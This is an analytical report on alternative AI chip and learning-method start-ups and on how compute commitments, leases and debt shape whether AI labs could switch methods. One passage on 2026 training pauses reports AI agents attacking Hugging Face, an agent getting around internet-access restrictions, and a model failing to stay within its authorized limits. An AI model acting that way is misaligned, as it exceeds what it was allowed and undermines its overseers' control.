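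Jacobs argues in *Nvidia's $20 billion Groq deal looks a lot like an acquisition* that Nvidia's deal with Groq neutralized it as an independent rival and gave Nvidia expertise it could use in future products. Groq raised $650 million in 2026 to rebuild itself as a cloud company, according to Dina's *Groq’s $650M raise rebuilds it after Nvidia* (2026). ServerNews reports in *Круг замкнулся* (2026) that Groq joined an Nvidia partner program that August, which certifies it to build and run systems based on Nvidia's accelerators.

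SambaNova, a California company that came out of Stanford, designed a chip that programmers can reconfigure so that data passes from one step to the next with fewer reads and writes to memory. It had raised about $1.1 billion by 2021. In April 2025 it cut 15 percent of its staff and shifted its focus from training AI models to running them. Intel then negotiated to buy it for a reported $1.6 billion, a third of its 2021 valuation, but the talks stalled. In February 2026 SambaNova raised another $350 million from investors including Intel.

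Etched began with the narrowest design of the five. In a 2024 post, it said it had built the transformer architecture into its chip, Sohu, so the chip could not run recurrent networks or most older image models. Etched warned that "our chips will be useless" if another architecture replaced transformers, according to a copy of the post published by the rival chip company Tensordyne.

Two years later, Etched, which had been built on the expectation that transformers would last, had apparently decided that flexibility was worth having. The company had a working chip in June 2026, less than three years after its first funding. In July, Etched (2026) called the hardware "architecture-agnostic" and said it was running Mamba, one of the recurrent designs that might have made Sohu useless. It told customers that they would not have to bet their infrastructure on one model design.

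Etched's valuation doubled to $21 billion in less than a month, and by August the company had raised $1.9 billion and signed more than $1 billion of contracts, according to Etched (2026). It had delivered its first rack only in July. Its first customer, the trading firm Jane Street, also led the August funding round, so its praise for the chip is not independent.

### Brain-inspired and analog hardware

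Intel has developed its spiking Loihi chips as a research program since 2017. In a 2021 review of the results, Mike Davies, who led the work, and colleagues found little or no benefit from running conventional deep networks on Loihi. But networks with more brain-like features, such as spike timing and constant feedback, performed some tasks with a small fraction of the time and energy that conventional methods needed. These tasks included searching for similar items and solving optimization problems, which are very different from writing software or answering questions.

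Intel's largest Loihi system, delivered to Sandia National Laboratories in 2024, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons. In 2025, Steven Abreu and colleagues ran a small language model, redesigned to avoid large matrix multiplications, on Loihi 2. In early measurements, it ran up to three times as fast as a transformer on a low-power GPU and used half the energy.

IBM moved further toward mainstream AI. Its 2014 TrueNorth chip ran spiking neural networks, but its successor, NorthPole, runs ordinary neural networks in low precision and keeps their weights beside the arithmetic units. In 2023, IBM reported that NorthPole recognized images with 25 times the energy efficiency of a GPU made with comparable technology. In 2024, IBM ran a language model with 3 billion weights on 16 of the chips. NorthPole cannot train models. The Spyre accelerator, which IBM began selling for its mainframes in 2025,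 is a separate design.

BrainChip, which is listed in Australia, sells a brain-inspired chip called Akida for small devices such as sensors. In 2024 it had revenue of about $0.4 million and a loss of $24 million, which it covered by selling shares. Low-power sensing is a real use, but these sales show little demand for Akida so far.

Mythic, an American start-up, performs matrix multiplication with electric currents. It stores each weight as the conductance of a memory cell, or how easily current passes through it. Applying a voltage to the cell produces a current equal to voltage × conductance, and currents that meet on one wire add up:

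output = sum of (input voltage × stored conductance)

Mythic's chip does the arithmetic where it stores the weights. Electrical noise limits its precision, and converting signals to and from digital form uses some of the energy this design saves. Mythic had raised about $160 million but had little revenue when it ran out of money in November 2022. It reorganized and raised another $125 million in December 2025.

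Rain AI wanted to change both the chip and the learning method. It helped develop a version of *equilibrium propagation* for networks of adjustable resistors. The circuit first settles into a stable state for a given input. A small current then nudges its outputs toward the correct answer, and the circuit settles again. Each resistor changes according to its own two voltages:

change in conductance ∝ (voltage before the nudge)² − (voltage after the nudge)²

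Training does not require a separate backward pass. In simulations published in 2020, Jack Kendall of Rain and colleagues trained such circuits to recognize handwritten digits about as well as conventional networks of similar size.

OpenAI signed a non-binding agreement in 2019 to buy $51 million of Rain's chips, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, invested in Rain personally. Rain later moved to a digital design. By May 2025 it had failed to raise $150 million and was looking for a buyer, according to press reports. It had previously raised only tens of millions of dollars, far less than an advanced chip can cost to design. Rain's failure is therefore weak evidence about equilibrium propagation, which it never tested on a large chip.

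Unconventional AI started with far more money. Naveen Rao, who had sold two earlier AI companies, co-founded it in 2025 and raised $475 million within months, at a valuation of $4.5 billion. In *80년 컴퓨팅의 규칙을 깨다…AI 컴퓨팅의 근본을 재설계하는 '언컨벤셔널 AI'*, he told 최 (2026) that computers waste energy by simulating neural networks with numbers. He compares his alternative to a wind tunnel, which tests a car in moving air instead of calculating the airflow. The company hopes to cut energy use a thousandfold by using the physical behavior of circuits to compute.

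In June 2026, Unconventional AI introduced Un-0, a series of models based on oscillators (Deutscher, 2026, *Unconventional AI debuts oscillator-based Un-0 model series*). By October it had made one test chip and nearly finished a second. Rao told Nellis that the company had expected to need five years to develop a product but was ahead of schedule (*Unconventional AI buys Israeli chip startup NeuReality to speed product development*). It bought NeuReality for its experience in finishing chips. Globes' *Energy efficient chip co Unconventional AI buys Israel's NeuReality* puts the price at $150–200 million, below the $220 million at which investors had valued NeuReality in 2023. It also notes that nobody has yet deployed analog circuits of Unconventional's type commercially.

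### Different ways of learning

Jeff Hawkins, who invented the PalmPilot handheld computer, co-founded Numenta in 2005 to work out how the cortex learns and build software on the same principles. Its early programs learned continuously from streams of data and were sometimes used to detect unusual events. By 2023, Numenta was selling software that ran ordinary language models faster on Intel's CPUs.

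Numenta's brain research continued as the Thousand Brains Project, which became a separate nonprofit. Its system, Monty, learns the shape of an object by moving a sensor across it, without backpropagation. In 2025, Niels Leadholm and colleagues reported that Monty learned to recognize 77 household objects with far less computation than a transformer needed, though this is a narrow task.

In 2017 Vicarious described a vision system based on the cortex that could solve many CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters websites use to keep out bots. On a test of reading text in photographs, the system beat a deep network trained on 300 times as much data. The company raised more than $100 million and turned to industrial robots. Intrinsic, a robotics company owned by Alphabet, bought it in 2022 for about $100 million, and Vicarious's researchers joined DeepMind. The vision system's built-in assumptions about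 outlines and surfaces helped it read letters, but the method did not lead to a general rival to deep learning.

Liquid AI grew out of work at MIT on networks inspired by a worm with 302 neurons. Each unit in these networks responds faster or slower depending on its input. The company has raised about $290 million, mostly in a 2024 round led by AMD. Its 2025 LFM2 language models, designed for phones and laptops, have ten main blocks that use short convolutions, which combine neighboring tokens, and six that use attention. Engineers train them with backpropagation, so they are much closer to mainstream models than one would expect from the company's origins.

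Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, started AMI Labs because he considers language models a dead end. In March 2026, the company raised $1.03 billion at a pre-money valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. The Decoder's *Investors bet $1 billion on Yann LeCun's vision for AI beyond LLMs* reports that it had about a dozen employees.

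AMI's method, JEPA, hides part of an image or video and trains a network to predict a compact description of the missing part instead of every pixel. This lets the network ignore unpredictable details, such as how individual leaves move. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that researchers in LeCun's circle published preprints in May 2026 in which they found support for the training target but also found that current models remain brittle. Meta's earlier JEPA models were transformers that learned by backpropagation on GPUs.

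David Silver, who led DeepMind's AlphaGo project, founded Ineffable Intelligence to build systems that learn by trial and error instead of from human text. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* describes agents that would predict the consequences of their actions and keep adapting for months or years. Continual adaptation is more brain-like than pretraining, but Silver's earlier systems also used backpropagation. Ineffable raised $1.1 billion at a $5.1 billion valuation in April 2026. By September it had added six people it calls co-founders, mostly from other AI companies (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*).

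### The cases side by side

The amounts are approximate, and the reasons are the best supported by the evidence, not settled facts.

| Company or program | Technical bet | Money raised | Latest known position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphcore | Many independent cores with built-in memory | $700 million | SoftBank bought it in 2024 | Few customers; unfamiliar software |
| Cerebras | Wafer-sized chips | $2.8 billion before its stock-market launch | Growing, but reliant on two customers | Very fast answers |
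| Groq | Built-in memory for running models | $1.4 billion or more before the Nvidia deal | Nvidia licensed its technology; now a cloud company | Speed that Nvidia wanted |
| SambaNova | Rearrangeable chips | $1.5 billion | Independent in February 2026 | Weak demand for training; moved to running models |
| Etched | At first, transformer-only chips | $1.9 billion | First rack delivered in July 2026 | Demand for cheaper tokens; too early to judge |
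| Intel Loihi | Spiking chips | Internal | Research program | No important task that needs it |
| IBM NorthPole | Memory beside arithmetic | Internal | Research chip | Efficient, but cannot train models |
| BrainChip | Brain-inspired chips for small devices | Sells shares to fund losses | Very small sales | Few customers |
| Mythic | Analog matrix multiplication | $300 million | Refinanced in December 2025 | Ran out of money before sales grew |
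| Rain AI | Analog chips with local learning | At least $33 million | Seeking a buyer in May 2025 | Too little money for a new chip |
| Unconventional AI | Computing with circuit physics | $475 million | Testing chips | Too early to judge |
| Numenta | Software modelled on the cortex | Mostly private money from its founder | Brain research now in a nonprofit | Useful only for narrow tasks so far |
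| Vicarious | Vision based on the cortex | Over $100 million | Alphabet bought it in 2022 | Strong but narrow method |
| Liquid AI | Networks inspired by a worm | $290 million | Sells small language models | Moved toward mainstream designs |
| AMI Labs | Predicting compact descriptions | $1.03 billion | Basic research | Too early to judge |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Learning from experience | $1.1 billion | Building its system | Too early to judge |

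### Why survivors turned to mainstream models

Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova all moved toward running trained models and selling access to them, partly because of software. A customer who trains a model on an unfamiliar chip has to adapt the program and may spend weeks finding errors, while one who buys access only sends and receives text over the internet and doesn't need to know which chip produced it. The supplier still has to write difficult software, but can do so once for thousands of customers.

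Supporting mainstream models also let these companies sell a product immediately. A chip that only ran an unproven learning method would have had no customers until somebody improved the method. NorthPole, Numenta and Liquid AI also moved toward mainstream models, from more brain-like starting points. This fits Hooker's hardware lottery argument, but one would also expect it if mainstream networks were simply more useful.

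Unsuitable hardware cannot be the whole reason that spiking methods have not caught up, because Intel has lent Loihi systems to outside researchers for years. They found tasks at which the chip excels but no general learning method that rivals language models. This test was limited, because Loihi has had far less money and software than GPUs, and a method that needed a very large spiking cluster might still have failed to show its value.

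### Failure rates and acquisitions

New companies often fail even with conventional ideas, so an AI chip company's failure does not show that its approach was too unconventional. Shikhar Ghosh of Harvard Business School estimated in 2012 that about three-quarters of US start-ups backed by venture capital do not return their investors' money. Three companies that designed chips for mainstream neural networks also did badly. Intel bought Nervana, Rao's first company, for about $400 million in 2016 and abandoned Nervana's chips in 2020 for those of another company it had acquired. Wave Computing went bankrupt in 2020, and Untether AI closed in 2025.

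The sample is also biased in both directions. It may understate how hard unusual ideas are to fund, because companies that never attracted investors left few traces. It leaves out successful ideas that incumbents developed themselves, such as the TPU. A high valuation is also not proof of success, since Graphcore had one and its investors still lost money.

When an alternative clearly worked, large companies were willing to pay for it. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology even though it had the most to lose from a rival to the GPU. OpenAI signed its deal with Cerebras in January 2026, about 16 months after Cerebras began selling fast access to models. These purchases added to GPU fleets without replacing them, so they are only modest evidence of what a laboratory would do if its GPUs became obsolete.

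None of the companies here demonstrated a better general learning method that incumbents then refused to adopt. Vicarious came closest, and Alphabet acquired the company and its researchers. These cases therefore give very little support to the claim that firms reject better methods to protect their capital. They are less informative about whether better methods went undiscovered because researchers lacked money.

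### How much money now reaches alternatives

Lack of money has become a weaker explanation since 2024, at least for famous researchers. Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence had raised $3 billion by late 2025, and World Labs, which Fei-Fei Li founded to build models of three-dimensional space, recently raised $1 billion. With the money raised by AMI, Ineffable and Unconventional, the total is about $6.6 billion, excluding Nvidia's 2026 investment in Safe Superintelligence.

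The same sum is about 0.9 percent of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest in 2026, but it is a lot for testing an idea. If AMI spent half its money renting H100s at $2.74 an hour each, it could run about 10,700 of them for two years, which is roughly six times the computing time Meta used to train Llama 3.1. AMI could not match Google's total output, but it could find out whether a promising method kept improving with scale.

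Nearly all the known hardware is conventional. Ineffable chose Google as its exclusive cloud supplier and will use one of the largest clusters of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, according to Computer Weekly's *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*. City AM's *Former Deepmind star lands $1.1bn backing for AI startup* lists Nvidia and Google among Ineffable's investors. Safe Superintelligence previously rented TPUs from Google and now expects Nvidia's investment to help it increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months, according to Dina (2026), *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*. Nvidia has also invested in AMI.

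Learning from experience can occupy a large cluster even when only a small part of the cluster does the training. DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate games for AlphaZero but at most 64 to train the network on those games. If Ineffable succeeds with a similar approach, the owners of today's clusters could copy it without replacing their chips. In that case, Nvidia would profit whether language models or learning from experience won.

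Investors are therefore funding the search for methods that suit existing hardware much more than the search for methods that don't. Unconventional, the main exception among the recently funded companies, must develop its chips and models together. AMI can use existing machines, but it will also need time. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, says that it begins with fundamental research and cannot release a product in three months or earn revenue in six. If its first billion dollars runs low before it has a convincing result, it will have to ask investors for more money to develop an unproven method, as Rain did in 2025.

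## How debt, contracts and investor expectations limit a switch

Large AI laboratories depend on outside money, as do start-ups with unproven methods. The laboratories have promised to pay for compute many years ahead, and they will owe most of that money whatever method they use. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, it had $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Earlier published totals of $518 billion and $807 billion counted different things, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* explains.

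About $70.7 billion of the $900.9 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, and a total of $451.6 billion falls due by the end of 2030. After the first year, Anthropic will owe an average of about $117 billion a year through 2030. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion.

### How a payment not yet made can bind a firm

A hypothetical laboratory has leased chips for five years at $10 billion a year and spends another $3 billion a year on electricity and staff to run them. It earns $16 billion a year and has $8 billion in the bank. Then a compatible method appears that produces the same output with 90 percent less compute.

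| Billions of dollars a year | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Lease payments | 10 | 10 |
| Running costs | 3 | 0.3 |
| Total cost | 13 | 10.3 |
| Profit at current prices (revenue of 16) | 3 | 5.7 |
| Profit if prices fall 60 percent (revenue of 6.4) | −6.6 | −3.9 |

As in Salter's replacement rule, the fixed payments cancel out, so the new method is $2.7 billion a year cheaper whatever the lease costs.

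The danger is that a rival with no lease could charge far less, because it could rent a tenth as many chips for $1 billion and run them for $0.3 billion. If prices fell by 60 percent, the laboratory would lose $3.9 billion a year even after switching, and its cash would run out in about two years, with three years of the lease still to pay. If it didn't switch, it would go bankrupt in less than 15 months. To break even after switching, it would have to rent out the idle nine-tenths of its chips for 43 percent of what it pays for them, or find enough new customers at the lower price.

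Lenders might also refuse to finance a switch that was clearly worthwhile. Suppose the new method needs $2 billion of different chips, which would pay for themselves in about nine months. The laboratory would still be losing money, and if it failed, a bank that had lent it the $2 billion might have to share whatever was left with the company that leased out the old chips. Economists call this problem debt overhang, which Stewart Myers described in 1977. The bank could protect itself by taking the new chips as security, or the old creditors could agree to accept less. If they refused, US bankruptcy law allows a company to reject leases it cannot afford. Debt overhang could delay one laboratory for months or years, but rivals without old debts could still use the method.

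Some cloud contracts distort the choice more than this lease does, because their price includes electricity and staff. A laboratory that had committed $13 billion a year to such a contract would save nothing by leaving the machines idle. New chips would add about $0.7 billion a year to its costs, so it would have a reason to keep using the old method until the contract ended, unless the new method produced better models. But the supplier could save $3 billion a year by switching the old machines off, so both companies would gain by renegotiating.

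### Loans secured on chips

A lender that takes chips as security can sell them if the borrower stops paying. In July 2025, for example, the cloud company CoreWeave arranged to borrow $2.6 billion until 2030 to buy equipment for a contract with OpenAI. Its lenders would lose money if CoreWeave stopped paying and the equipment sold for less than the remaining debt.

A much larger deal followed in October 2026. Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that will buy Broadcom chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic from 2027, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. The deal is worth $63 billion. The chips are Google's TPUs, which Broadcom produces and Anthropic leases for five years. If Anthropic fails to pay, Broadcom has agreed to cover part of the loss:

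Broadcom's payment = 72.5% of the amount outstanding − sale price of the equipment

If $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $10 billion, Broadcom would pay $19 billion and the lenders would lose $11 billion, less anything they recovered from Anthropic. If the equipment were worthless, Broadcom would pay $29 billion and the lenders would still lose $11 billion. Broadcom therefore bears most of the risk that a new method makes the chips obsolete, up to about $43 billion, and it would have to pay while orders for its chips were falling.

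The type of chip affects this risk. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA told Fortune that TPUs would be harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia's GPUs, because fewer customers can use them. That difference would matter if Anthropic failed for ordinary commercial reasons, but if a new method suited neither kind of chip, GPUs would be hard to lease too.

### Long leases on buildings

In October 2025, Meta set up a joint venture with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl to develop its Hyperion data center in Louisiana, at a cost of about $27 billion. The funds own 80 percent of the venture, which owns the buildings and their power and cooling equipment. Meta leases these for an initial four years, with options to extend. If Meta leaves during the first 16 years and the site has lost too much value, Meta must compensate the venture, up to a limit. Blue Owl's investors and the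 bondholders who lent the money bear any further loss.

This arrangement does little to tie Meta to one method. Meta can change the chips without leaving the building, and it can leave after four years, though leaving would cost it money. Oracle took on more risk. At the end of November 2025, it had committed to $248 billion of leases that had not yet started, nearly all for data centers and cloud capacity, with terms of 15 to 19 years. Its largest AI customer, OpenAI, had reportedly agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from it over about five years. If OpenAI does not renew, Oracle will have to find other uses for much of that space. It could probably do so if AI developers switched to a method poorly suited to existing hardware, but a method that needs little computing could leave Oracle paying rent on empty data centers into the 2040s.

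### Commitments to buy compute

Under a take-or-pay contract, a customer pays for an agreed amount even if it uses less. Anthropic has promised Google at least $121.3 billion between April 2026 and July 2033, Amazon $110 billion by April 2036 and Microsoft at least $44.9 billion, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). Anthropic can cancel only if the supplier seriously breaks the contract. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," it told investors in a draft prospectus quoted in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. If Anthropic went bankrupt, its suppliers would bear the cost of unused capacity instead.

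The totals overstate how firmly Anthropic is bound. When the total was $895.4 billion, $213.8 billion of it was subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and permits. The SpaceX contracts are the clearest example. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. But from March 2027 it can leave with 90 days' notice, which would cost roughly $9 billion, and SpaceX would then have to find another customer. The original agreement let either party leave, according to a passage of SpaceX's prospectus quoted by Willison (2026), so SpaceX could also take its chips back.

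OpenAI's plans have also been flexible. In November 2025, Sam Altman put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Three months later, CNBC reported that the company was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. The two figures cover different periods, but the second implies a slower build-out than many people had assumed from the first.

A commitment to spend with a cloud company may restrict the choice of learning method less than a lease on particular machines, because the cloud company could start offering different chips. Anthropic already uses its own software to spread its work across Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. Using several kinds of chip gives it more bargaining power, but all four are built mainly for matrix multiplication, so the variety would not help much with a method that relied mainly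 on other operations.

Suppliers' loans link finance to hardware more directly. Anthropic can issue up to $42 billion of notes to Broadcom to cover payments on its equipment leases, and Google and AMD also tie some of their funding to their own equipment, according to UA.News. A laboratory that wanted an unfamiliar kind of chip would have to find the money elsewhere. Anthropic has told investors that selling shares could give it more freedom to choose its equipment. Supplier lending is better evidence for the entrenchment view than the size of the commitments, because it affects which new chips a laboratory can afford.

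### Share prices that assume growth

Anthropic sold shares at $83 each on November 18, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). They closed the next day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). An earlier valuation target of more than $2 trillion rested partly on Anthropic's forecast of $190–200 billion in revenue in 2028 (Observer, 2026, *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market*). That forecast is nearly three times the company's annualized third-quarter revenue.

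Shares have no repayment date, and shareholders bear the loss if growth disappoints. A lower share price would still affect the company, which would raise less from selling new shares and have to give employees more of them. Anthropic's notes to Broadcom make the effect of a lower price worse. They normally pay 9 percent interest, but if Anthropic fails to meet certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13 percent and Broadcom may exchange the notes for shares at 85 percent of the market price. At $97 a share, $42 billion of notes would convert into about 510 million shares, and at half that price into more than a billion.

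Investors are betting on revenue, though, not on a particular way of training models, and would probably welcome a cheaper method if Anthropic had it first. A greater difficulty is the time a switch would take. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A lab that spent a year rebuilding its models with a new method would also have to keep improving the old ones, and would need enough compute for both.

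Anthropic's seven founders jointly control 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters (Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*), so impatient shareholders could not easily overrule its management on a switch.

### What companies tell investors about obsolescence

Anthropic's prospectus lists 88 risk factors, and the financial ones mostly concern demand, competition and supply. Anthropic warns that customers pay for what they use while many of its costs are fixed, so slower growth could leave it short of cash and more likely to default (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*). Kahn (2026) stresses the same mismatch in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, since customers can leave at any time. Anthropic also expects that its margins may shrink when new hardware arrives before the revenue to pay for it (Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s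 IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*), and that the differences between leading models may narrow.

NDTV Profit's list of the five main risks in Anthropic's filing does not include a new learning method. But if a rival had one, Anthropic would face lower prices and lose customers, and the filing covers both risks. Anthropic is more worried about having too little compute than too much. It told investors that future demand would be "limited principally by the availability of compute." It usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and when demand exceeded what it had booked, it bought $5 billion of short-term compute at much higher prices, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*.

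In its annual report for 2024, Amazon said it had shortened the assumed life of some servers because technology was developing faster, particularly in AI. It also took a charge of about $920 million for retiring some equipment early. But Amazon was describing better hardware, not a change in how models learn. OpenAI has filed confidentially for a stock listing, so its risk factors are not yet public.

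### The pauses of 2026

Two laboratories paused some of their training in the summer and autumn of 2026, which should have been hard to do, even briefly, if fixed payments forced them to keep going. OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and it delayed its largest planned run until August 28. It paused training of its most capable models again in September, after an agent got around restrictions on internet access. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in tests. Anthropic wrote on August 31 that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

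These decisions refute the strongest version of the claim, that a laboratory with large commitments cannot afford to stop, but they are weak evidence against milder versions because stopping cost fairly little. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. That is about $430 million a week, so two weeks with every machine idle would have cost less than 1 percent of its $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. Only some training stopped, and a laboratory short of compute could have used the free machines to serve customers.

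The pauses are even weaker evidence of how a laboratory would handle a change of method. Both laboratories kept their models, chips and customers, and expected to resume with the same techniques. Neither had to write off equipment, borrow for new hardware or compete with a rival whose costs had fallen by 90 percent. A year-long pause, while payments continued and competitors kept releasing models, would be a better test of financial pressure, but it still wouldn't test willingness to switch.

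Anthropic's statements suggest that it worries more about competitors than creditors. In its draft prospectus, the company said it needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to remain competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the first public version of the prospectus, filed in October, that Anthropic will not slow frontier model development unless the rest of the industry does too. On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary over safety and not to bend to "business or political pressure." That promise has not yet been tested in a year of falling revenue. Although competition discourages a pause, it would push a laboratory to adopt a clearly better method.

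### Firms with other income and firms that borrow

Alphabet's operations, mostly advertising, brought in about $165 billion of cash in 2025. If a new method made its accelerators obsolete, Alphabet would face a huge write-off, but it could keep paying its bills and buy different chips without borrowing. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are in a similar position, though their finances are tighter than before. Yeni Şafak reports that both Google and Meta were raising new money for data centers in late 2026.

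Anthropic earns almost all its revenue from AI, but it has roughly $210 billion in cash and short-term investments after raising about $79 billion by selling shares. That would cover nearly three years of payments at the first year's rate, but less than two at the later rate. Its bonds are rated BB+, one step below investment grade. It could pay for a switch now, but might not be able to in 2029 if its revenue has fallen short by then.

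CoreWeave has the least flexibility. Its customers choose the learning methods, and it borrows against GPUs that would lose value if those customers adopted a method that ran poorly on that hardware. If customers wanted different chips, CoreWeave would have to seek new loans while still repaying the old ones.

This comparison suggests that a rich company could adopt a method ill-suited to its existing hardware sooner than an indebted one could, even if the indebted company's managers were keener to switch. But the rich companies are also exposed to the others' debts. Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, sell it compute and resell its models. If AI proves less profitable than expected, the International Monetary Fund fears a "triple whammy" of falling share prices, debts that are harder to repay and promised revenue that never arrives. A better method discovered outside these companies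 could have the same effect, because Google would lose income from Anthropic just when it needed to replace its own chips.
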